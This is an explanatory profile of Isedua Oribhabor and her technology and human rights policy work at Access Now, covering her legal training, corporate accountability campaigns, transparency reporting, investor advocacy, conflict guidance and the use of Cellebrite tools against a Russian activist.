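# Isedua Oribhabor: career in technology and human rights policy at Access Now

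## Who is Isedua Oribhabor, and what training led to technology policy?

Isedua Oribhabor is a US-trained lawyer who works on the human rights responsibilities of technology companies. She is the Business and Human Rights Manager at Access Now, an international non-governmental organisation that defends the digital rights of people and communities at risk. Business and human rights is the field of law and policy that covers what companies owe to the people whose rights they affect. Access Now's staff page, *Isedua Oribhabor*, gives her job title and lists work under her name as recent as 13 October 2026. A second biography, also titled *Isedua Oribhabor*, is on the website of Match Group, which owns Tinder. It gives the same job title and the fullest account of what she did before, and lists her seats on a board and several committees.

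Access Now began during the 2009 Iranian election, when a team of technologists formed to help people get back online while the government was blocking internet access. That work continues through the Digital Security Helpline, which went public in 2013 and gives technical help around the clock, in nine languages, to activists, journalists and human rights defenders. Access Now says it has handled more than 10,000 cases. It also runs RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology that started in 2011 and had 9,329 registered participants in 2022, and a grants programme that had paid 6.1 million dollars to 124 grantees by the end of 2021. Its advocacy staff lobby governments and companies, and organise campaigns such as #KeepItOn, a coalition of more than 345 organisations against internet shutdowns. Oribhabor's work is part of this advocacy. The organisation has more than 130 staff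 on five continents. It takes some of its money from companies, which it also criticises, but it publishes the support it receives and its audited accounts.

### Education

Oribhabor earned her undergraduate degree at Princeton University and then studied law at Fordham Law School in New York. Her biographies don't give the year of either degree or the subject she studied at Princeton. Fordham Law News' *Join Us in Welcoming Our Newest Class of Stein Scholars* (2015), a notice of 22 September, lists her among that autumn's first-year students. The J.D., the professional law degree in the United States, normally takes three years of full-time study, so she probably graduated in 2018.

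Fordham's Stein Scholars programme prepares students for careers in public interest law, meaning legal work for causes, for government or for people who could not otherwise afford a lawyer. It began in 1992 and lasts the whole degree. According to Fordham Law School's *Stein Scholars in Public Interest Law and Ethics*, scholars currently take a course in basic lawyering skills, a clinic, a course in professional responsibility and one on a subject such as poverty law or disability law. They spend their first summer at a public interest organisation or government agency, with a stipend, and meet every week during term. These details may have differed in 2015.

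In her second year, Oribhabor was also a Crowley Scholar. The Crowley Program is narrower than Stein. It trains students to be international human rights lawyers and has always emphasized fact-finding. Fordham now selects about eight students at the end of their first year, according to the Leitner Center's *Crowley Program in International Human Rights*. They take a general course in human rights or international law and a seminar on the methods of human rights work, including fieldwork, litigation and its alternatives, and legal research. They travel when a project requires it.

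The 2016–17 project concerned land in rural South Africa, where colonial and apartheid laws had left the rights of people on communal land unrecorded and therefore insecure. A community could lose its land without consultation or compensation when somebody wanted it for development. Communities whose land had minerals, petroleum or good soil for farming were most at risk. In May 2017 a Fordham team spent two weeks on fieldwork that included the Eastern Cape, KwaZulu-Natal, Gauteng and the Western Cape, and interviewed residents, activists, members of parliament, officials, traditional authorities and academics. The Leitner Center, Fordham's centre for international law and justice, names Oribhabor as one of the six students who went.

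Access Now says that her work at this centre "sparked her interest in Business and Human Rights", which she went on to pursue in the technology sector. It does not specify which work. The South African project seems most likely, although it was at least as much about the state and traditional authorities as about companies, and involved business mainly through mining. Zenande Booi, the Crowley Fellow who worked with the students that year, later wrote an opinion article arguing, in the Leitner Center's (2018) summary, that South Africa was privileging mining over communities' rights to the surface of their own land. This is a standard business and human rights problem, in which the state sets the terms, a company benefits, and nobody consults the people who live there. Someone could apply the same analysis to a government that buys surveillance equipment, but the link between this trip and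 her career is an inference.

Her other law degree is a master's from Universidad Pontificia Comillas in Madrid. Access Now calls it an LL.M. in International Business Law, and Match Group calls it "International and European Business Law". These are almost certainly the same degree, since *Partner University*, a BU School of Law page for Boston University students, uses the longer title for an LL.M. at Comillas. The course covers the institutions of the European Union, EU and international regulation of business, and how lawyers practise and enforce that law. Boston University students can spend their third year in Madrid and leave with both degrees. Neither biography dates Oribhabor's degree, so it is unclear whether she did something similar from Fordham or went to Madrid after graduating.

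### Work before the move to New York

The New York City Bar Association job that Oribhabor's Match Group biography mentions last among her earlier posts came before law school. Fordham Law News reported in September 2015 that she had spent the previous two years as Project Coordinator of the Planning & Estates Law Project, a pro bono (free of charge) project associated with the Bar Association. The project helped low-income New Yorkers with wills and estates. She interviewed people who wanted help, organised legal clinics, and drafted memos and petitions. Over the same period she was a literacy mentor at the Reading Team, an education charity in Harlem.

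Oribhabor studied corporate influence on US lawmaking at the Center for Constitutional Rights, a legal advocacy organisation in New York. She also researched genocide prevention in South and Southeast Asia at the Auschwitz Institute for the Prevention of Genocide and Mass Atrocities. Match Group gives no dates, job titles or publications for either post. One of them could have been the summer placement that the Stein programme requires, but that is a guess. Of her work before Access Now, the research on corporate influence is the closest to her present job because it also dealt with how companies use their power, though in Congress rather than the technology industry.

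She joined Access Now as a Legal and Policy Fellow, working with its policy team in Latin America, and later moved to New York. Access Now does not date the fellowship or the move, or say where she moved from. The items found under her name on Access Now's page *Isedua Oribhabor* begin on 30 April 2019, and several of the earliest fit the Latin American post. An article published on 8 May 2019, in Spanish and English, discussed a submission on digital rights in Bolivia that Access Now and two partner organisations had made for the Universal Periodic Review, the United Nations procedure in which governments examine one another's human rights records. A guide in Spanish to the Latin American sessions at that year's RightsCon in Tunis followed in June.

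Other items from the same spring deal with Iran, Egypt, Gambia, Iraq and Italy, and from the end of May a growing number are about companies. The items don't give her job title, so she may still have been a fellow when she began the corporate work, or she may already have left the fellowship. The next record of her role is from a talk at Fordham on 27 October 2020. By then, according to the Leitner Center's *Leitner Human Rights Speaker Series* (2020), she was Access Now's US Policy Analyst and also covered business and human rights.

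### The UN Guiding Principles

The common reference point in this field is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. They have three parts, usually shortened to "protect, respect, remedy". States have a duty to use laws, regulation and courts to protect people from abuses by companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. They should avoid infringing those rights and deal with the harm they are involved in, even where the local government does not make them. People whose rights a company has harmed must have access to remedy through a court or a complaints procedure, which the company itself may run.

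The Guiding Principles use "duty" for states, which have bound themselves by human rights treaties, and "responsibility" for companies. A company that ignores the Principles breaks no law unless a national statute requires the same thing. Access Now's *Four years to a first draft*, an article on UN negotiations over a binding treaty, called the Principles an important first step that leaves a gap in accountability because they are voluntary.

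Oribhabor (2019), in *Revised draft UN treaty on business and human rights*, discussed the next version of that treaty. She was pleased that its preamble now referred to the Guiding Principles, because governments and companies already supported them and the treaty could build on that work. She objected that the draft still offered victims no clear route to a remedy and did not reflect Principle 6, under which states should promote respect for human rights among the companies they do business with. She argued that a government hiring a technology company can set conditions from the outset. Negotiations have continued for years since her article, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Binding treaty* listed a twelfth session for October 2026.

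What the Guiding Principles expect of a company day to day is human rights due diligence. In ordinary business use, due diligence is the checking a company does before a deal, mostly for debts and legal liabilities on the other side. The human rights version looks for risks to people, who may have no part in the deal at all. It has four steps:

1. The company identifies the harm that its own activities and its business relationships do or could do, and consults the people affected.
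2. It acts on what it finds, by changing a product, a contract or a decision, and gives someone the authority and budget to see this through.
3. It tracks whether the change worked.
4. It accounts for all this publicly.

The process then starts again, since products and customers change. In Access Now's examples, a company that wants to sell networking equipment to a government could first study how that government carries out surveillance, and a social media platform could consult women journalists who have been harassed on it. Some countries have made parts of the process compulsory. French law, for example, requires companies to publish "Vigilance Plans" that describe how they find and reduce risks in their supply chains and dealings with customers.

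Under the Guiding Principles, how much a company must do about a harm depends on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it, or is directly linked to it through its operations, products or services. Oribhabor opened her 2019 article with the Cambridge Analytica affair, which can illustrate all three, although she did not divide it up this way.

A company causes a harm when its own conduct is enough to bring it about. Cambridge Analytica, a data analytics company, caused a violation of privacy when it obtained personal information about 50 million people through Facebook and used it to target advertising at narrow groups of voters. A company that causes harm should stop the conduct and give the victims a remedy.

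A company contributes to harm when it helps or encourages someone else to cause it, or when its conduct causes harm in combination with that of others. Facebook is a fair example because it let outside apps collect data about users' friends without those friends' consent. The US Federal Trade Commission later fined Facebook $5 billion. A company that contributes to harm should end its own part, help provide the remedy, and use its leverage, meaning its power to change the behaviour of the others involved.

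Direct linkage applies when a company did nothing to bring about a harm, but its product or service played a part in it through a business relationship. Suppose a hosting company had rented Cambridge Analytica the servers that held the data, on ordinary terms and with no reason for suspicion. It would not owe the victims a remedy, but it would still have to use its leverage over Cambridge Analytica and, if that failed, consider ending the contract.

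Companies have an interest in calling their involvement a link rather than a contribution, because a contributor has to help remedy the harm. But a company's position can change. If the hosting company found out what was on the servers and renewed the contract anyway, it would struggle to argue that it was still only linked to the harm.

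## What did the US Policy Analyst post involve?

Oribhabor was Access Now's US Policy Analyst by 21 November 2019, when the organisation quoted her under that title in a press release about Apple. Access Now gives no start or end date for the post, but she still had the title in April 2021, when the organisation wrote to Spotify about a patent. *MTN transparency could shed new light on digital blackouts in Africa*, an Access Now press release of 12 November 2020, calls her Business and Human Rights Lead, but by March 2021 she was US Policy Analyst again. Fordham's notice of October 2020 gave her both subjects, so this was probably one job with two titles. Much of the work concerned companies outside the United States.

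It isn't always clear what Oribhabor wrote herself. Her Access Now author page includes joint work and press releases, even one from a Taiwanese ministry. It also lists the November 2019 letter to Apple, which Peter Micek, Access Now's General Counsel, signed. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which collects allegations against companies and their replies, republished several of the articles with bylines, which are better evidence of authorship than the listings.

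### The Ranking Digital Rights letters

The most regular work was a letter campaign based on Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme that scores large technology and telecommunications companies on their published human rights policies and practices. Its researchers check more than 300 aspects of company policy, grouped under governance, freedom of expression and privacy, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025). In 2019, only seven of the 24 companies scored above 50%, and Microsoft scored highest with 62%. The scores measure disclosure, so a company that publishes nothing scores badly however it behaves, and a company can gain points for explaining how it carries out internet shutdowns.

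On 3 October 2019, Access Now wrote to senior executives at all 24 companies and asked each for one improvement based on the scores. Access Now's *You have one job* (2019) explains that the organisation chose requests that a company could meet soon and that mattered most to people at risk, such as journalists and activists. The companies had until 16 October to answer with a plan. The Resource Centre then published the letters and replies and marked the companies that had not responded.

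*If you could ask tech companies to make one change* (Biddle, 2019) gives the example of Bharti Airtel, a large Indian internet and mobile provider. Jammu and Kashmir had already experienced 55 internet shutdowns that year. The government ordered them, but companies like Bharti Airtel had to cut the connection. Access Now wanted the company to disclose the shutdown requests it received, so that customers would know who had ordered a shutdown, why, and for how long. Bharti Airtel did not reply.

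By March 2020, Oribhabor (2020), in *Stepping up to the challenge*, could count public replies from 10 of the 24 companies. This was a worse response than in earlier rounds, and the rate did not recover much afterwards:

| Round | Companies | Public replies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| 2018 | 22 | 15 | 68% |
| 2019 (to March 2020) | 24 | 10 | 42% |
| 2021 (to 20 July) | 26 | 11 | 42% |
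| 2022 (to mid-September) | 14 | 6 | 43% |

The list of companies changed between rounds, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Response rates also varied between groups of companies. In 2019, Access Now asked nine companies about demands from governments and others to shut down networks, block content or hand over data. Going by the list in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now asks for at least one improvement* (2020), only Telenor, Vodafone and Yandex answered, compared with seven of the other 15 companies.

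Reminders seem to have increased the number of replies. In 2021 only three companies met the 1 June deadline, and three more replied soon after. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre then wrote to the remaining 20, and five had answered by 20 July. Access Now's *Checking up on Big Tech* (2021) added a twelfth reply, from the African telecommunications company MTN, on 26 July.

Some companies replied without promising anything, either admitting that they could do better or pointing to policies they already had. Kakao, a South Korean messaging company, is one of the more encouraging cases. In 2019 Access Now asked it for a formal commitment to freedom of expression or privacy. Kakao replied, and in the 2021 round it repeated a commitment to regular human rights assessments of its policies. In 2022 it described a new human rights and technology ethics team, and it had the highest score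 of any platform based outside the United States. Axiata, a telecommunications company, got much the same request in 2019 but did not answer, and Access Now had to ask again in 2021. It is hard to say how much of Kakao's progress came from the letters, since the company may have been more willing to change in the first place.

The 2022 scorecard covered 14 digital platforms but no telecommunications companies. None earned a passing grade, although Abrougui, Dheere and colleagues (2022), in *Key Findings from the 2022 RDR Big Tech Scorecard*, found that the average had risen slightly. Oribhabor (2022), in *Access Now calls on 14 big tech companies*, reported replies from Yahoo, VK, Kakao, Meta and Microsoft, and later Amazon. Access Now had asked Meta, Facebook's parent company, to be more open about government demands for censorship. Meta was the only company to dispute the scorecard's standards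 and findings in its reply. Rydzak and Ucciferri (2022), in *RDR affirms Meta can do better if they try*, responded on behalf of Ranking Digital Rights and stood by the results. At the next assessment of the big platforms, in April 2025, the World Benchmarking Alliance judged that companies were stagnating on their main human rights commitments and that some had become less transparent.

### Apple and app removals in China

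The October 2019 letter to Apple asked the company to commit to freedom of expression as a human right and to improve its oversight of decisions that affect access to information. Access Now soon wrote again because Apple had removed the Chinese version of the Quartz news app and HKmap.live, a map that people in Hong Kong used to follow police movements during the protests. *Open letter on affirming Apple’s commitment to freedom of expression* asked Apple to publish a human rights policy, restore the two apps, consult human rights groups and journalists' associations, and disclose its position on data sharing. In the press release, Oribhabor argued that Apple is powerful enough for its practices to set industry standards.

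Apple replied on 13 February 2020 that it "has and always will consider freedom of expression a fundamental human right" and would consider giving more details. Later that month, its shareholders voted on a proposal, organised by the campaign group SumOfUs, for Apple to report whether it had publicly committed to freedom of expression. The proposal failed but won 40.6% of the vote, compared with less than 10% for similar ones in 2016 and 2018. Access Now's *A bite of the Apple* counted the reply and the vote together as a win, and asked Apple to explain its App Store content policies and how it applied them. It did not report that Apple had restored either app.

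Apple published a human rights policy later in 2020, which met the first request. NDTV reported that experts thought the size of the shareholder vote had pushed the company to respond. The letters may have helped, but investors had more direct influence over Apple than Access Now did.

The policy did not end the removals. In 2021 Access Now was still asking Apple to clarify how it decided which apps to remove, and in March 2022 it urged shareholders to demand more information about government censorship requests. In 2024 the dispute shifted to Russia, where Apple had removed virtual private network apps, which people use to get around blocked websites. Human Rights Watch (2024) published a joint letter accusing Apple of giving in to an authoritarian government despite its stated commitment to freedom of information and expression. Critics had made the same complaint in 2019, when Apple did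 not yet have a written policy they could quote.

### Transparency reports: Zoom and MTN

In transparency reports, companies regularly publish figures on matters such as content removals and government demands for user data. Users generally can't see these demands, such as a police request for their messages. Oribhabor and Micek (2020), in *Transparency reports are one of the best ways for companies*, argued that the reports let people outside a company push back against government abuse, understand surveillance laws in different countries and see which companies resist improper requests. They wanted reports to cover demands from governments and private parties, orders to block content, and companies' enforcement of their own rules. Google published the first transparency report in 2010, and about 70 companies had followed by 2020, but Oribhabor and Micek saw a steady decline in reporting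 over the previous few years.

Zoom had no such report when the pandemic moved much of working and social life onto its video calls. On 18 March 2020 Oribhabor signed Access Now's *Open letter* (2020) to its chief executive, Eric Yuan. She asked Zoom to disclose:

- how many government requests for user data it received from each country, and how often it complied
- when it gave user information to governments
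- when it told users about a request or a data breach
- how it secured and retained data, including its use of encryption
- its rules on what people could say or show, with figures on enforcement

Zoom first said it was considering the request, according to IAPP's *Access Now calls for Zoom transparency report*. On 1 April, Yuan announced that the company was preparing a transparency report. Two weeks is very fast for this kind of campaign. Access Now credited its letter and mounting pressure from policymakers and other groups, which seems fair given how much criticism Zoom faced that spring. Access Now then asked other video conferencing companies to publish or update their own reports.

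Zoom now publishes figures on government requests worldwide, how it responded, and whether it disclosed the content of calls and chats or only information about them. The figures also cover government requests to stop a meeting or keep someone out of one. US law allows Zoom to give the number of national security requests only in broad bands, such as 0 to 499. Zoom's report leaves out requests from civil lawsuits, which are among the private demands that Oribhabor and Micek wanted companies to include. It also doesn't cover the enforcement of Zoom's own content rules.

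In 2019, Access Now asked MTN, a South African company with about 250 million customers in Africa and the Middle East, for information about shutdowns and got no reply. MTN was then accused of helping governments censor people through at least eight internet shutdowns in 2019, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *MTN did not respond to allegations*. Civil society groups renewed their demands after the company's leadership changed, and MTN published its first transparency report in November 2020. Access Now knew of only one other major company based in Africa that had published one.

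Oribhabor welcomed MTN's report, then examined it two weeks later with a colleague, Bridget Andere, in *MTN’s first transparency report marks a milestone, but raises questions*. They praised MTN for naming the laws and authorities behind requests in each country. But MTN combined shutdowns, SIM card matters and other restrictions on service into one number, so readers could not tell how many shutdown orders it had received.

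The legal errors were more worrying. For Nigeria, MTN cited three bills that parliament had not passed. For Ghana, it cited an article of the constitution about property, and a communications interception law that Oribhabor and Andere could find no public record of. They argued that if MTN had used those Nigerian bills to judge the more than 4,500 requests it received from the government, it had failed to protect millions of people. They also wanted to know how MTN resisted improper requests and whether governments had installed interception equipment on its networks.

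MTN has made considerable progress since then. It still reports every year, most recently in its *2024 Transparency Report* (2025). Ranking Digital Rights' *MTN Group Limited* gives it 42% in the 2026 index, up from 16% in 2019 and second among telecommunications companies. MTN also disclosed more than any of the others about how it handles shutdown orders, information Access Now had requested. However, it no longer gives figures for the interception requests it complies with, and it leaves Iran out of its shutdown disclosures, saying it owns only a minority of the Iranian operator. In early 2026 it also left the Global Network Initiative, whose member companies must accept independent assessments of how they protect privacy and free expression.

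### Facebook's human rights policy

Facebook published its first company-wide human rights policy on 16 March 2021, 17 years after the company was founded. Access Now had commented on a draft. Facebook's *Our Commitment to Human Rights* (2021) promised a yearly report and a fund for human rights defenders facing serious threats. The company also promised to challenge attempts to weaken end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a conversation read it.

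Access Now was encouraged by Facebook's policy but thought it came far too late. Facebook had recently blocked the accounts of civil society organisations in Australia in response to a law it opposed. Oribhabor said that with a policy in place, users, investors, regulators, courts and Facebook's own staff could point to a specific commitment when the company broke it. This makes it harder for the company to say that nobody agreed on a standard, though it doesn't make the commitment enforceable.

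Access Now also asked Facebook to involve its human rights team in senior decisions, appoint a director with expertise in human or civil rights, and report regularly on how it was carrying out the policy. By July 2022 Access Now was calling on the company, by then renamed Meta, to release its full assessment of its effects on human rights in India. Relations had worsened by February 2025, when Access Now's *Our rights are at stake* accused Big Tech companies of enabling the far right and discussed an announcement Meta had made in January.

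### Writing on US law and policy

The part of Oribhabor's work closest to her job title dealt with US legislation, especially the lack of a general federal data protection law. Access Now's *The wild west of COVID-19 exposure mapping*, published under her name in June 2020, examined apps that track where people have been or whom they have been near to help health authorities trace infections. Apple and Google had built a Bluetooth tool for such apps and documented its privacy protections, but most states that wanted an app chose something else. South Dakota's app used location data from WiFi, cell towers and GPS. An official app in North Dakota had reportedly shared sensitive data with Google and Foursquare, a location data company. Some apps had detailed privacy policies, but no federal rule required them to delete data or limit who received it.

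The article supported the Public Health Emergency Privacy Act, a bill to limit the collection of COVID-19 data and ban its use for advertising or discrimination. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) agreed that it was a good start but noted that people who refused to join a tracking programme could still lose access to jobs, public places or government benefits. Congress did not pass the bill. Brookings' *How our outdated privacy laws doomed contact-tracing apps* later blamed weak privacy law for the apps' failure, which supports the article's argument that Congress needed to act.

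Two months later, Access Now published *A digital rights agenda for 2021 and beyond*, written for the political parties before the presidential election. Access Now lists it under both Oribhabor and Eric Null, its US Policy Manager. It proposed a federal law that would limit what data companies may collect, instead of relying on users to click "agree". The law would let people sue over violations, create a new authority to enforce it, and allow states to pass stronger laws. After the election, Access Now presented the same agenda to the incoming Biden administration. Broad privacy bills stalled in Congress in 2022 and 2024.

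The agenda's other demands have had mixed results. Access Now wanted the government to restore net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must not favour some traffic over other traffic. The Federal Communications Commission brought it back in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025. Access Now also opposed two bills that it thought would weaken encryption, and both lapsed when that Congress ended. It wanted platforms to explain their content moderation decisions and remain free to make them.

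*Augmented reality & augmented risks* (Leufer, Pisanu and Oribhabor, 2020) discussed technology that places digital images over a view of the real world. To make a cartoon figure stand on a table, the software has to measure the table, and so may collect a great deal of information about someone's home. The article's example was Nintendo's Mario Kart Live, in which a toy car drives round the player's living room. Access Now asked Nintendo and the game's developer, Velan Studios, what data the game collected and where it went. Both replied, and Access Now added Nintendo's answer to the article. Nintendo said the game did not make detailed maps of homes or collect information about players' surroundings, which, if true, makes it a poor example.

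Its argument about glasses is stronger. A stranger who films a family in the park with a phone has to hold it up, so the family can object. With camera glasses, the family may never notice, and the wearer can cover or disable a recording light. Facial recognition could then identify them. Much of privacy law deals with companies and governments, but the wearer is an ordinary customer. The three authors wanted companies, regulators and digital rights groups to agree on safeguards before the glasses became common. Facebook's Ray-Ban smart glasses went on sale within a year, and in September 2021 Access Now told people not to buy them. That December it was still calling on governments and companies to deal with the risks, now together with EFF.

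## What has the business and human rights post involved?

Oribhabor was still US Policy Analyst in April 2021 and became Business and Human Rights Manager some time after that. Access Now does not give the date. She had been writing to companies since 2019, and from 2022 she and her colleagues also wrote to the companies' investors.

It is again hard to tell which work was Oribhabor's, because Access Now has also had an Investor Advocate, Laura Okkonen. The World Economic Forum's page *Laura Okkonen* describes the advocate's work as supporting the business and human rights programme. Okkonen had previously run human rights work at Nokia and Vodafone.

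### Pressure through investors

More than half of the companies that Access Now wrote to in 2019, 2021 and 2022 ignored its letters. Shareholders are harder to ignore. They can raise a problem privately with management, put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting, vote against directors, or sell their shares. Most shareholder proposals in the United States are only advisory, so a board can lose a vote and still do nothing. But directors need the same investors to re-elect them, and a large vote in favor can lead a company to act even when the proposal fails, as probably happened with Apple in 2020.

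On 9 March 2022, Access Now and six other organisations published *Navigating the Surveillance Technology Ecosystem*, a due diligence guide for investors. The others were the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Russian site agentura.ru, the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, Paradigm Initiative, the Mexican group R3D, and Heartland Initiative, which advises investors. The seven organisations consulted investors, digital rights advocates and due diligence specialists. The guide is meant to help shareholders find human rights problems across a company's whole value chain, including its suppliers and customers, and then prevent or reduce them. Its main examples are facial recognition and the Pegasus spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group.

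Heartland Initiative's president, Sam Jones, argued that threats to human rights are increasingly "threats to the bottom line". This gives investors who care only about returns a reason to act, but only where abuse costs a company money through lawsuits, sanctions or lost customers. A surveillance company's customers may be the people committing the abuse.

In May 2022 Access Now addressed Google's plan for a cloud region in Saudi Arabia. A cloud region is a group of data centres where customers rent storage and computing. Keeping data in a country makes it easier for its government to demand or seize it. US prosecutors had already charged two former Twitter employees in 2019 with spying on users for Saudi Arabia. A shareholder proposal called on Alphabet, Google's parent company, to commission a human rights assessment of its planned expansion of cloud centres, and on 30 May Access Now published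 a letter urging shareholders to vote for it.

The proposal failed. Access Now complained on 9 June that management had voted it down and that the company was ignoring an "independent shareholder vote", presumably the votes of investors outside management. Alphabet's founders hold shares with ten votes each, which together give them more than half of all votes, so other shareholders can embarrass the company but cannot outvote the founders. Google opened the region in November 2023.

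In August 2022 Access Now also asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to make sure that new rules on environmental, social and governance ratings would give investors accurate information about companies' effects on human rights. Investors need this information to know which companies to press.

### Platforms and user data

Several statements from the same year concern content governance, the rules and processes platforms and governments use to decide what people may post and what others see. In February 2022, Access Now wrote to Spotify's chief executive, Daniel Ek, about misinformation on the service.

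In May it asked Twitter's shareholders and financial backers not to approve the sale to Elon Musk unless the deal included human rights safeguards. Musk completed the purchase that October. In September 2024 the company, by then called X, removed all the transparency reports it had published under its previous owners since 2011. Access Now's *Ten years of tracking transparency* (2025) called this a clear attempt to reduce accountability.

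On 5 July 2022 Access Now objected to TikTok's plan to impose personalised advertising on adult users in Europe, and a week later TikTok paused the plan. Access Now presented the pause as a response to its demand, but Italy's data protection authority had also just issued a formal warning. The authority probably had more influence because it can fine TikTok. In December Access Now asked Safaricom, a Kenyan telecommunications company, to delete biometric data that Access Now said the company had collected unlawfully while registering SIM cards.

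### "Tech and conflict"

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 forced technology companies to decide quickly whether to stay in Russia and Belarus. On 10 March, Access Now told them that complying with sanctions was not enough. Fuller advice followed on 18 May 2023 in *Tech and conflict*, a guide with Oribhabor as its only named author. The guide described the industry's response to wars as a "hodgepodge" of voluntary measures. Some online platforms had acted promptly over Ukraine after failing to do so over Syria and Myanmar. Oribhabor wanted companies to plan for conflict before it began.

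The guide is based on heightened due diligence. In ordinary due diligence, a company looks for ways it may harm people. Where there is armed conflict, the UN Guiding Principles call for the company to examine its effect on the conflict as well. For example, a mobile operator might treat its customers well and still provide the communications that one army depends on. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, which promotes the Principles, says "Businesses are not neutral actors" even if they take no side. At a minimum, Oribhabor wants a company to assess its effects on the people most at risk, consider what its presence does to the conflict, and give priority to consulting civil society groups.

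#### Before entering a market

The guide covers two phases, the first of which is market entry. This can mean opening an office, but also signing a contract with a new government or offering an existing service in a new region, so a company can enter a country without sending anybody there. Oribhabor lists questions to answer first, including:

- Are the courts independent, and can people get a remedy when someone violates their rights?
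- Does the law require police requests for data to be necessary and proportionate?
- What concerns does the export control regulator have about the country?
- Who will use the technology, and what could happen if they misuse it?
- Does the company have a plan for resisting unlawful demands for customer data?

She also argues that companies should count human rights safeguards as part of the cost of entering a market. If the market is profitable only without them, it is better to learn this before launch than during a war.

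#### When conflict has begun

In the second phase, the company is already there and has to decide whether to leave. Oribhabor doesn't think there is a simple answer, and says much depends on where the company sits in the "stack", the layers of technology from cables and networks up to apps. If a network operator leaves, people may lose their only secure means of communication. A social media platform that stays without strengthening its human rights processes may spread false information and make the violence worse.

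This compares the danger of a telecommunications operator leaving with the danger of a social media company staying, but either kind of company can cause harm by leaving or by staying. People also use social media to find relatives and document attacks. An operator that stays may have to help the government, and Oribhabor notes that Myanmar's military reportedly pressed telecommunications companies to hand over user data or install surveillance systems. The two kinds of company differ mostly in how easily they can be replaced. People can often move to another app, although they may lose their contacts and audience, but a new mobile network takes years to build. Oribhabor therefore tells companies to check whether there are alternatives that no party to the conflict owns or controls.

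Leaving can also be partial or temporary. A company can suspend operations, stop making money from a service while keeping it available, or close. It needs a plan for its customers' data and any equipment it leaves behind, and should try to preserve evidence of abuses in case courts can use it later. If it sells the business, the contract should restrict misuse, and someone must be able to enforce it. When sanctions push a company out, Oribhabor recommends working with civil society groups, which have sometimes won exemptions that kept services available to people at risk.

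Telenor's sale of its Myanmar network shows why the terms of a sale matter. The Norwegian operator sold the network in March 2022, a year after the military coup, to a Lebanese investment group whose local partner had reported ties to the military. Customers kept their phone service, but their records went to the new owners. A contract clause would have been hard to enforce against a buyer backed by the army.

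#### Would a worse company enter instead?

Companies with relatively good records often defend entering a repressive country by saying that a worse company would go in otherwise. Oribhabor replies that these companies should ask whether they can give people there the same protection as people elsewhere, because everyone deserves the same respect for their rights. This is a good reply because outsiders can compare a company's conduct in two countries, whereas any company could claim that a hypothetical rival would have done worse, and nobody could check.

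It doesn't fully answer the argument, though. Suppose an operator resists nearly all improper demands for data at home but could resist only half in the new country, while its likely rival would resist none. The operator fails Oribhabor's test, yet people in the new country would be safer using its network than the rival's. She seems aware of the problem, since she also warns companies against using risk assessments as a blanket reason to stay away, which could leave people dependent on insecure services. She does not explain how a company should choose when it can't offer equal protection and the alternative is worse.

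The answer probably depends on the product. People need a phone network, so a somewhat better operator can do them some good. Activists gain very little from the good reputation of a company that sells tools for breaking into their phones. The argument also assumes that the better company will keep behaving better once it has staff and equipment in the country. A company could make this more believable by publishing, before it enters, which demands would make it leave.

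The Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting on internet policy, listed Oribhabor first among three speakers for a 90-minute workshop on the same subject in 2023, with 'Gbenga Sesan and Alia Yofira Karunian. The workshop description repeats part of her guide almost word for word, so she or a colleague probably helped write the description. The plan included case studies and a set of good practices for companies, investors and civil society. The programme entry does not confirm that the session took place or that she spoke.

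### The Transparency Reporting Index

Access Now began indexing companies' transparency reports in 2014, the year after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance. It relaunched the index in January 2025, and both the index and the accompanying article appear under Oribhabor's name on its website. The original index covered only companies that published figures on government requests. The *Transparency Reporting Index* (2025) also includes companies that publish figures only on how they enforce their own rules, because a platform can restrict speech without a government request.

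The index lists 85 companies, about two thirds of them based in the United States. Only two, MTN and Liquid, are African, and Liquid's reporting covers a single year. Access Now was encouraged by new reports from smaller companies and from outside the technology sector, but some companies had stopped improving. Three years after the letter to Ek, Spotify still had not announced any plans to publish a report.

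The index shows which companies report and for which years, but it doesn't grade the reports. A company qualifies by publishing statistics on either subject, so MTN's first report counts despite its legal errors. Access Now excludes companies whose products it considers fundamentally incompatible with human rights, arguing that transparency cannot improve them. So far it has excluded only NSO Group. The list dates from November 2024, and the Global Network Initiative's *Exploring best practices for transparency reporting and user notice* (2026) mentions plans to update it within a year.

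### Surveillance companies in 2026

In May 2024 Access Now questioned Google about its role in the war in Gaza. By 2026 the items under Oribhabor's name were about companies that sell surveillance tools directly to governments. The first was Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose Universal Forensic Extraction Device copies data from a phone already in police possession, unlike spyware, which infects a phone while its owner is still using it.

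#### Cellebrite in Russia

Access Now's *Russia used Cellebrite tool to jail activist* (2026), which Oribhabor wrote with her colleague Natalia Krapiva, is about Andrey Pivovarov, the former director of the opposition group Open Russia. Cellebrite announced on 18 March 2021 that it was ending sales to Russia and immediately halting the licences of government agencies. Russian authorities took Pivovarov off a plane on 31 May. Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital surveillance, later examined his iPhone and found with high confidence that someone had used Cellebrite's tools on it on or around 17 June.

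A forensic report that Pivovarov received during his criminal case supports this. In it, Russia's Interior Ministry named the Cellebrite products it used between 15 June and 12 July. Officials searched his messages for the names of associates and opposition figures, but they could not get into his MacBook, which had a password and encryption. A court sentenced Pivovarov to four years in prison, and he left Russia in the prisoner exchange of August 2024. Citizen Lab's *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist's Phone With Cellebrite* concluded that the authorities kept using the tools for political repression after Cellebrite cancelled its contracts.

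Cellebrite did not dispute that Russia had used its tool on Pivovarov, according to The Next Web (2026). It said that any use in Russia after March 2021 was "entirely unauthorized" and that the old equipment would not work on modern devices. This may be true, but it doesn't help Pivovarov, whose phone was current at the time. The Russian human rights group First Department also suggested in 2024 that officials may have received software updates years after Cellebrite said it had ended its services, which is some evidence that Russia did not merely keep old machines running.

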